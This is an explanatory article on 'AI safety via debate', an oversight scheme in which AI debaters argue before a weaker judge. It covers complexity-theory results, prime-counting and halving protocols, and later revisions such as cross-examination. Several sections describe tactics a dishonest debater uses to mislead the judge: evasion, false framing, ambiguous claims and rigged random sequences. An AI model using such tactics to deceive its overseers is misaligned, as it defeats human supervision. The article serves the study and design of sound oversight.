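# AI safety via debate as a problem in complexity theory: the 2018 model, its revisions and their link to experiments

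## What is AI safety via debate, and which ideas from complexity theory does it use?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue over a question, a person judges which of them won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. The paper describes debate in the language of complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve, and most later theory of debate does the same.

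### What a person can supervise

Training steers an AI system with a signal of good behaviour, and for many tasks that signal has to come from people. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how a person can give that signal. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting photographs or picking up a block with a robot's gripper, and the system learns by imitating them. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but people can still judge the result. Hardly anyone could work out the motor commands for a robot's backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot did one.

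In other tasks, people can't reliably judge the answers either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the social sciences. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one, and a reader who saw only the paper could easily miss this. A supervisor could train the system to point out flaws as well as to give answers, but an alleged flaw may be spurious, and so may the objection to it, and so on. In debate, two sides continue this exchange of arguments and objections until they reach something that the person can decide.

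### The rules of the 2018 game

The simplest version has two debaters and a judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's win is the other's loss, and each debater plays to make its own win as likely as possible.

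For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to do something like pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Debaters choose which answers to defend instead of being assigned sides, so two debaters who both know the right answer can both give it. After training, users can stop after step 2 and take the answer, because the purpose of the debate is to produce the training signal.

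Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer. The judge may have felt sure after each of these statements and been wrong, so the judge's confidence is no reason to stop. The debate ends when one debater no longer hopes to change the judge's mind with another statement.

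The debate leaves out much relevant material, such as the beaches in Bali, the Alaskan summer and Hawaii. Irving and colleagues picture the full case for an answer as a tree, in which every point branches into all the possible replies to it. A debate follows one path down the tree. Nobody could read the whole tree, but a path is short, and if two strong opponents chose every step, its endpoint is evidence about the rest of the tree. This only works if the rules are stricter than those of ordinary conversation. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should have lost, because Bali was enough to beat the answer she gave. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur who could never evaluate a professional's opening move can still count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

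The comparison also shows a weakness, since the amateur would learn very little about the opening from a game between a professional and a beginner. Beth Barnes, who had run trial debates between people to test the rules, made the same point about debate in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. A transcript that one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the loser raised the available criticisms. Barnes expected debate to provide a good training signal over many games, so that a system trained for a while to win would end up giving correct answers.

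Whether that happens depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a debater does best by being honest. They hoped it would also follow that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that training by self-play can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They said the claim is empirical and could be true in one setting and false in another. Their evidence was a small experiment on images of digits and some informal games between people.

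The claim fails in some settings. Suppose two debaters watch a coin land and the judge will never see it. The liar can say "tails" as easily as the honest debater can say "heads", and neither can refute the other. So the claim can hold only for lies that a chain of replies can connect to something the judge can check.

### Replacing the judge with an algorithm

Because nobody can prove a theorem about what a person will find convincing, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, which takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. *H* has to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters get unlimited computing power. This setup is meant to isolate how far a weak judge's supervision can reach when the systems it supervises are as capable as possible. If a question is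 out of reach in this model, the limit comes from the judge or the rules, and smarter debaters won't help.

Complexity theory studies yes-or-no problems and identifies each one with a *language*, the set of all inputs for which the answer is yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of PRIMES, the set of prime numbers, which contains 7 but not 8. Solving the problem means deciding whether any given number is in the set. The restriction to yes-or-no problems is less limiting than it sounds, because standard techniques recover a longer answer from a series of yes-or-no questions.

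Four classes of problems come up again and again in the theory of debate.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. PRIMES is one of them. Trying every possible divisor of a 100-digit number could take around 10<sup>50</sup> steps, but the running time of some cleverer tests grows only as a power of the number of digits.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) use it in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* to explain why supervising a stronger system is possible at all. For the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)", the choice of *a* true, *b* false and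 *c* true is a proof that can be checked in one pass along the formula. Finding such a choice can be much harder, since *n* variables allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential search in the worst case.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long the computation runs. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether there are more than *k* primes below some 100-digit number. A machine can check the numbers one at a time, storing only the current number, a running count and some working space. This takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is also in PSPACE.

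NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time, so the proofs may be exponentially long. For example, a short program can describe a map of 2<sup>*n*</sup> countries by computing, from the numbers of any two countries, whether they share a border. Deciding whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match is a problem in NEXP. A valid colouring proves that the answer is yes, but it has 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries.

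Each class contains the one before it. Complexity theorists have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP. Nobody has proved even that P is smaller than PSPACE, though almost everyone in the field believes it. The theoretical advantage of debate over a judge working alone depends on that being true.

Irving and colleagues match complexity classes to kinds of supervision. Tasks that a person can demonstrate correspond to P, and those a person can only judge correspond to NP. They proved that debate between perfect players reaches all of PSPACE. They also wrote that the complexity arguments "are analogies only", and that they did not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve everything in PSPACE. They drew the more modest conclusion that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck.

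That modesty seems right, because *H* is very different from a human judge. It never makes a mistake and has no prejudices, and the theorem lets the theorist choose a suitable *H* for each problem, which isn't possible with a human judge. Lechner and colleagues object that the existence of a winning strategy for the honest debater does not mean that training can find it. They also suspect that the advantage of AI systems over people will lie less in raw computation than in facts about the world that the systems have learned. A theory that assumes debaters already play perfectly can't address either point.

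### Oracles, transcripts and proofs

A polynomial-time algorithm is an awkward model of a person, because nobody can write human judgement as code. Later models instead represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) is aimed at tasks such as drafting a contract. A procedure for checking a contract of 300 clauses might ask the oracle whether each clause means what the client wants, and accept the contract if all 300 answers are yes. The procedure is an ordinary algorithm *M*, written *M*<sup>*O*</sup> when it has access to the oracle *O*. The number of queries the judge makes matters most, because each one represents some of a person's time. The debaters can query the oracle too, but for them a query represents a trained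 model's prediction of what a person would answer.

A *transcript* is the written record of every step of a computation or argument. For adding 3, 5 and 9, it could be the running totals 3, 8, 17. A dishonest debater who wants the total to be 18 might write 3, 9, 18. Only the step from 3 to 9 is wrong, since 9 + 9 is 18. If an opponent points to that step, the judge only has to check whether 3 + 5 = 9. Several debate protocols work this way on computations with millions of steps, and the judge never has to look at the other steps.

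*Completeness* means that a correct claim wins if it is defended honestly, and *soundness* means that a false claim loses however its defender plays. A good protocol needs both, since a judge could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim. When a protocol involves chance, these guarantees are stated as probabilities. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use, debater *A* defends the answer yes and debater *B* attacks it. If the true answer is yes, an honest *A* must win with probability at least *c* against every possible opponent. If the true answer is no, no strategy for *A* may beat an honest *B* with probability above *s*. The definition requires *c* > 1/2 > *s*, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*.

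Debate is also related to an older model with only one prover, the *interactive proof*. An untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier and tries to convince it that a claim is true. *Interactive Proofs*, a university lecture (Kreiker, 2010), introduces the idea with a pair of socks. The prover tells a blind verifier that one sock is red and the other yellow, then hands them over and says which is which. Out of the prover's sight, the verifier flips a coin to decide whether to swap the socks, then holds them up and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million.

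Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover of this kind can establish any claim in PSPACE, so in theory one prover does as well as two debaters. But his theorem requires an exact mathematical description of the computation. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that the theorem is false when the computation can consult an oracle, and these models treat human judgement as an oracle. Two competing provers avoid this problem, which is the main theoretical reason for having a second debater.

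### The models in order

- 2018: Irving and colleagues show that perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge.
- 2020: Barnes and Christiano add cross-examination, in which a question goes to a copy of a debater saved from earlier in the debate, which does not know what came later, and so extend the reach of debate to NEXP. In the same year Barnes describes the obfuscated argument, a false argument with a flaw somewhere that neither debater can feasibly locate.
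- 2023: Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduce doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge far less.
- 2025: Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have one side split a claim into subclaims and the other assign them probabilities.
- February 2026: Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge must read, and find that the logarithm of the question's length is roughly enough.
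- July 2026: Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the second debater for computations that survive a few wrong answers from the oracle, or whose oracle has a simple algebraic form.
- October 2026: Li and colleagues give a protocol for the same problems as prover-estimator debate in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

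## Why can debate between perfect players settle every question in PSPACE?

Irving and colleagues reach their theorem by adding turns to the debate one at a time. The judge *H* and the debaters stay the same, and only the number of statements *H* reads before deciding the question *q* changes.

### Adding turns

If the debaters say nothing, the judge alone gives the answer, *H*(*q*). A judge working alone can solve exactly the problems in P, which correspond to learning by imitation, or supervised learning.

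If one debater, Alice, may make a statement *x*, she can offer evidence for the judge to check. The answer to *q* is yes exactly when there is an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This is the class NP, with *x* as the proof, and it corresponds to reinforcement learning on people's verdicts.

With a second statement, Bob can reply. Suppose the question is whether some circuit with 50 gates gives the same outputs as a given circuit with 100. Alice produces a 50-gate circuit, and Bob looks for an input on which the two circuits disagree. The judge runs both circuits on Bob's input and compares the results. Without Bob, the judge would have to try every input, and a circuit with 60 input wires has more than 10<sup>18</sup> of them. Alice can win if there is a circuit *x* such that for every input *y* the comparison favours her, which logicians write as ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*,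 *x*, *y*). Problems of this form make up Σ<sub>2</sub>P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves the debate up one level. Most complexity theorists believe that every level is larger than the one below it, but nobody has proved this.

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|---|
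| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ<sub>2</sub>P | two-round games |
| *n*, a fixed number | ∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …) | Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P | *n*-round games |
| polynomially many | the same formula, longer for longer questions | PSPACE | games of variable length |

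In the last row, the number of turns can grow with the length of the question. Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper shows that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

The proof takes two sentences, because a textbook theorem does most of the work. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time *H*, and a number of turns *n* polynomial in the length of *q*, such that the answer to *q* is yes exactly when

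∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …)

is true. Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob the values marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening from which she can win whatever Bob says, and a good answer to each of his replies. If the formula is false, Bob has a good answer to everything Alice says. Either way the player on the right side wins, and *H* only has to evaluate the final position.

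The formula ∃*a* ∀*b* ∃*c* ((*a* or *b*) and (*b* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)) shows why it matters that the players take turns. Alice sets *a* to true, which satisfies the first bracket. The other two brackets together require *b* and *c* to differ, so she always wins by waiting for Bob to choose *b* and then choosing the opposite for *c*. If she had to choose *c* before Bob moved, he would always win by copying her value. Similarly, a debater only has to answer the objection that the opponent actually raises.

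A debate of this kind can't settle questions outside PSPACE. If the debaters hear everything and the debate has polynomial length, a machine can work out who wins by trying all lines of play one after another. It only has to remember the current line and a few partial results along it. A debate with 300 one-bit statements has 2<sup>300</sup> possible lines, but each takes only 300 bits to store. So the problems that perfect debaters can settle are exactly those in PSPACE.

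### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes. For example, there are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, she must also say how many lie below 8, which fixes her count for 8 to 15. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names a half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

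| Numbers in dispute | Alice's claim | Her split | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 and 15 |
| 14 and 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice has now said that 15 is prime. The judge checks that number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. Until then, the judge has only had to check that each of Alice's splits adds up. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too. If she had truthfully said six, with 4 + 2 as her first split, Bob could have disputed any half and would still have ended at a true statement about a single number.

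A debate over sixteen numbers takes four splits, and each doubling of the range adds one more. A debate over all the numbers below 10<sup>100</sup> takes 333 splits, after which the judge tests one number for primality.

Bob has to do much more work than the judge. In each row he had to know the true count for at least one half to tell which half was wrong. If he had guessed, he would have found the bad claim about 15 one time in sixteen. For a range up to 10<sup>100</sup>, guessing has essentially no chance of success, so Bob needs exact prime counts for enormous ranges. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps for numbers of *n* bits, or about 10<sup>50</sup> steps here. An honest Alice has the same problem at every midpoint, while a Bob who falsely attacks her doesn't need to know any of the counts. The theorem ignores this difference in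 effort because it gives both players unlimited computing power.

### Halving a computation

The same method settles disputes about long computations, as long as nothing in them is random. Suppose Alice claims that a program will be in a certain state after 1,048,576 steps. She must also give its state halfway through. If her claim is wrong, then either the program doesn't get from the start to that halfway state in the first half of the steps, or it doesn't get from there to her final state in the second half. Bob picks the half that is wrong, and Alice gives the state at its midpoint. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single step, and the judge runs that step. The program can run for exponentially many steps, provided that its state stays short enough to write down.

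Halving also explains why the textbook theorem behind Theorem 1 is true. A machine with *S* bits of memory has only about 2<sup>*S*</sup> possible states, apart from some bookkeeping. If it runs for longer than that, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. So about *S* halvings are enough to settle any dispute about what the machine does, and each statement in the debate describes one state. The number of halvings and the length of each statement are both polynomial whenever *S* is. In the formula, "there is a midpoint" is Alice's move and "for both halves" is Bob's.

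Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer used this argument in *Alternation* (1981), 37 years before the debate paper. They studied an *alternating machine*, which can branch into several continuations at any step. At some branches it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at others only if all of them do. To simulate a machine with limited memory, the alternating machine guesses a middle state with the first kind of branch, checks both halves with the second kind, and repeats. They proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. They also showed that limiting these machines to a fixed number of switches between the two kinds of branch gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, the middle rows of the table of turns. Theorem 1 was therefore an old result mathematically. The 2018 paper added the interpretation that the two kinds of branch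 are two trained systems and a person does the final check.

### Two debaters or one prover

Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means a single prover can also settle every question in PSPACE. The prime debate shows why this is surprising. Suppose it had no Bob and the judge picked a half at random each time. Alice could lie only about 15, and the judge would catch her one time in sixteen. Over a range of 10<sup>100</sup> numbers, the judge would almost never catch her. A single-prover protocol therefore needs a way to make her lie visible almost wherever the judge looks.

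It does this with algebra. The verifier replaces true and false with 1 and 0, "*x* and *y*" with the product *xy*, and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. The polynomial also has values at numbers such as 5 or 17, which don't correspond to truth values. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover lies about the polynomial at one stage, the verifier's random choice of number will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to defend at the next. This continues until the verifier can check the last claim directly. The verifier's random choices serve the same purpose as Bob's moves in a debate.

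Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, make the connection exact. If the verifier in a single-prover protocol flips its coins in public, the protocol is a debate in which one debater makes random moves. Shamir's theorem then means that, for problems in PSPACE, a random opponent can replace a perfect one. This requires changing the rules of the game, and the new rules depend on a written formula that the verifier can turn into a polynomial. Human judgement doesn't come in that form, so the single-prover theorem fails for a black-box judge. The halving argument doesn't need a formula for each step, because the judge only has to carry out one step, which may consist of asking a person.

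### Earlier games with competing provers

The main result of Condon and colleagues is that debates can still settle exactly the problems in PSPACE when the judge reads only a small part of the debate. Their example is a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few bits of an argument between two candidates. They prove that a suitable format lets the voter pick the right winner with high probability. The judge flips a number of coins that grows with the logarithm of the question's length, and reads the same number of bits however long the question is.

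The protocol starts from the game on formulas, in which the players take turns setting variables. Because the judge skips most of the game, a losing player can cheat by misquoting the opponent or changing an earlier move, which keeps the game from ending. To prevent this, each player must restate in every round its own earlier choices and its answers to the opponent's challenges. The judge reads the last round from each player. If the two rounds together contain a finished game, the judge checks the formula. If they don't, a player has been stalling, and the judge compares one randomly chosen earlier exchange with the final two rounds.

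With *n* variables and *g* rounds, a true claim defended honestly always wins, and a false one wins with probability at most 2(*n* − 1)/(*g* − 3). For 100 variables and 10,003 rounds, that is just under 2 per cent. A second construction uses error-correcting codes so that the judge reads only a few bits instead of a few rounds. The debates are long, but Drucker later showed, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, how to make their length nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that judges the ordinary debate.

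All the debates so far are public, since each debater hears everything the other says. Complexity theorists have also studied *refereed games*, in which the judge can privately question each of two opposing provers. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that refereed games with polynomially many turns can settle every problem solvable in exponential time. This class, called EXP, contains PSPACE and is probably larger. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, their proof relies on the algebraic technique that others had developed for single-prover proofs. According to the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, even one private question to each prover, with one answer from each, is enough for all of PSPACE. The machine that settled public debates by trying every line of play fails here, because a prover can't base its answer on a question it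 didn't hear. Later debate protocols that go beyond PSPACE also rely on hiding something from a debater.

A more practical related model is *refereed delegation*, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum studied in work published in 2013. A client with little computing power gives the same computation to several servers it doesn't trust, and wants the right result as long as at least one is honest. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as a similar model with competing provers. The servers run computations that a real machine can finish, so an honest server can defend its result, whereas an honest player in the 2018 model of debate may have to do far more work than any machine could.

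### The parallel with amplification

Irving and colleagues came to debate while trying to understand *amplification*, another proposal for supervising AI systems, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published in 2018. In amplification, a person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answer so that it can handle harder subquestions next time. In the example about primes, the person would ask how many primes there are below 8 and how many from 8 to 15, then add the two numbers. The system would have learnt each of those counts from two smaller ones.

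Counting the primes takes four levels of splitting in both amplification and debate. In amplification, the answer at the top depends on all sixteen numbers at the bottom, whereas debate follows only the branch that the debaters disagree about. Debate corresponds to a definition of PSPACE by games of polynomial length, and amplification to one by recursion of polynomial depth, so in theory they should be able to handle the same questions.

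Debate and amplification differ when a question has a great many possible subquestions. To find the best holiday destination among 1,000 candidates by comparing pairs, amplification needs about ten levels. A debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can. Bob does the searching, so the person never has to think of the right subquestion. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification gains the same advantage if a second system learns, by competing against the first, to ask the questions that would expose a wrong answer. The two proposals are then nearly the same, and their assumptions about people are also similar. Debate requires that it be harder to lie than to argue against a lie, and basic amplification requires that it be harder to lie than for a person to question the lie.

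### What perfect play leaves out

The first assumption that later theorists attacked was unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object in the 2023 paper that the honest player in the 2018 protocol has to simulate a computation of exponentially many steps. No real system could do that, and the theorem doesn't cover the case where the honest player can't finish the simulation while the dishonest player needs only a lie that is hard to detect.

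Small mistakes also add up. In the debate about primes below 10<sup>100</sup>, suppose Alice has hidden one false prime and defends it perfectly, while Bob picks the wrong half only one time in a hundred. Bob must choose correctly 333 times in a row, which he has about a 3.5 per cent chance of doing. Over the four splits of the small example, he would succeed 96 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They hope that players close to optimal play will miss some arguments without trying to mislead the judge, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

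The protocol for primes also relies on the counts for two halves adding up to the count for the whole. Many judgements combine different kinds of evidence, such as a strong reference and a weak interview when deciding whether to hire someone. One debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it's unclear whether it gives the right result otherwise. Even averaging a million measurements is awkward, because the debaters need about 20 halvings to settle the answer, and at each one the judge has to understand which measurements they are talking about.

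A polynomial number of turns may still be more than a person will sit through. Irving and colleagues want the judge, in such cases, to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. Suppose a debate is limited to 100 moves and the question is who wins a certain game. Alice can claim that nobody can settle it within 100 moves. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within the limit, he refutes her claim; otherwise it stands. This works only if the players are strong and the judge strikes the right balance, since debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know.

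Randomness causes a problem that even perfect players can't overcome with the halving protocol. Suppose the question is what typically happens when someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, and Alice claims that it comes up heads every time. Bob asks for the halfway point, and she says 500 heads out of 500. Both halves of her story are possible, so Bob can't show that either is false. When the debate narrows to a single toss, Alice says it came up heads, and the judge has no reason to object because a fair coin does that half the time. Yet the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>. The same thing can happen in any simulation with noise, such as a forecast of traffic or prices, because a dishonest debater can choose noise that looks ordinary at every step but leads to an extremely unlikely result.

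This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. If the question includes a list of random numbers fixed in advance, the simulation has only one correct outcome and halving works again. But an honest debater would have to reproduce that outcome exactly. Irving and colleagues think real systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially in a chaotic environment, where a tiny early change can greatly alter what happens later.

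They considered two other replies. Bob could point to a suspicious quantity, such as the absence of tails in any stretch of tosses, when random fluctuations should cancel out. That works for coins, but they don't believe such a giveaway exists in general. Bob could also present a second simulation, just as plausible step by step, that would lead to a different decision, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to a fair sample. They left the problem open in 2018, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to it in 2023 with protocols for human judgements that are themselves random.

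## What does cross-examination add?

In Theorem 1, the debaters argue over exact statements, but people rarely speak that exactly. Someone debating in ordinary language can wait to see which part of an argument is attacked before deciding what a word in it meant. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that knows nothing of the debate after a chosen point. The rule came out of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. In theory, it also extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to at least NEXP.

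### Debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe six months of this work with Long Ouyang and Irving. They used people as stand-ins for future AI systems. If an employer pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers. Rules that reward human experts for honesty might also work for training an AI system, and rules that fail with people would probably fail there too.

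The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The team gave up on a question about slinkies because nobody could find a compelling explanation of the behavior seen in videos, which left an honest debater with no argument.

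At first the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had no help or had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the team then brought in better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each.

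A dishonest debater could keep the argument from settling on any one point. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Dishonest debaters could also frame the problem wrongly at the start, then make claims that were each true within that framing. Barnes told Filan that a more careful reader wouldn't solve this. When two physicists each allege a flaw in the other's argument, they know which allegation to pursue, but a judge can't tell.

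So the team replaced free text with a stricter format.

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or contests each objection.
4. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches a set depth, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the debate.

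The debaters write simultaneously, so neither gains by going first. The judge assumes that at least one of them is completely honest, so a clear lie loses the debate, and the judge can accept any claim that both debaters accept. In theory, it does no harm if this assumption is false, because honesty is still the best strategy as long as an honest debater usually beats every kind of liar, however the judge rules between two liars. Barnes and colleagues were less sure that this works in training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a mostly dishonest system little reason to become slightly more honest.

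The rules left open who picks the objection in step 4, and to be cautious the team let the dishonest debater pick. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) later made debaters give up a small part of their score to make the choice. A debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach the mistake, and win the points back, while one who attacks a sound argument loses points and finds no mistake.

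The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide, but did not report accuracy figures to compare with this target. They tested the rules mostly on themselves because the debates still had failures that were easy to find. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. The team collected tactics that beat honest debaters, which is good evidence that such tactics exist but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

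### The ambiguity problem

Splitting arguments into small claims created a new problem, because a short claim without its context can easily be read in more than one way. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7. Her total is wrong because it counts 5 twice, but Bob can't show this by attacking only one of the claims.

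| 5 belongs to | Three primes in the first half | Two primes in the second half | The halves add up to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first half | true | false | true |
| the second half | false | true | true |
| both halves | true | true | false |

But Alice only has to defend one cell, not a whole row, and she picks the row after Bob has picked the column. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

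The same thing happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't show that the total displacement rises. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase.

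In the example about primes, Bob could ask Alice where 5 belongs before choosing his attack. This fails when defining a concept takes more words than the judge has time to read. Barnes and colleagues list several readings of "the displacement due to the iceberg", which differ over whether to count the air and whether to measure the volume under the waterline or the weight. Penalising ambiguity doesn't solve the problem, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have only 250 characters.

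### Questioning a copy

Barnes first wanted the debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave up on this because nobody can foresee all the questions a hostile opponent will ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what the debater learned later.

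The cross-examination rule lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote a particular statement. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters, and the debater can quote them to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes it.

If Bob asks a copy of Alice where 5 belongs, the copy doesn't know which half of her argument he will attack. If it says the first half, Bob attacks the count for the second half. If it says both, he accepts both counts and attacks the addition. Alice could have her copies answer at random, but Bob may ask about ten times and choose which answers to show. If each answer is a coin flip, ten answers will include a contradiction 99.8 per cent of the time. A copy could also say that the question makes no sense, but then Bob can quote that reply when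 Alice tries to rely on the claim.

Barnes and colleagues wrote that the rule seemed to help in practice, but this was an impression from several examples, not a measurement. They also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rule.

### A stand-in for people

A language model's answer depends on its fixed weights, the text in front of it and some random sampling. To question a debater as it was after round 2, a researcher gives the same model the transcript up to round 2, followed by the question. The researcher can easily repeat this ten times to get ten independent answers. If the debater is an AI agent that keeps notes elsewhere, the researcher would also have to clear those notes. Nobody can reset a person this way, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes.

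One substitute for cross-examination is to go back to an earlier round if Bob's answer about a statement he made there isn't what Alice expected. Bob commits to a meaning, and they replay the debate from that point. This requires good faith from both debaters, because one who was about to lose could keep going back forever.

The other substitute, which the team had not tested, uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners, Carol and Dan, wait outside. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of something he wrote in round 2. Dan comes in, reads the debate only up to that point, along with private notes that the judge never sees, and answers the same question as Bob. Carol then reads the whole debate and both answers, and her team wins if she correctly guesses which answer is Dan's. If Bob adjusted his answer to suit the later debate, Dan's should look different.

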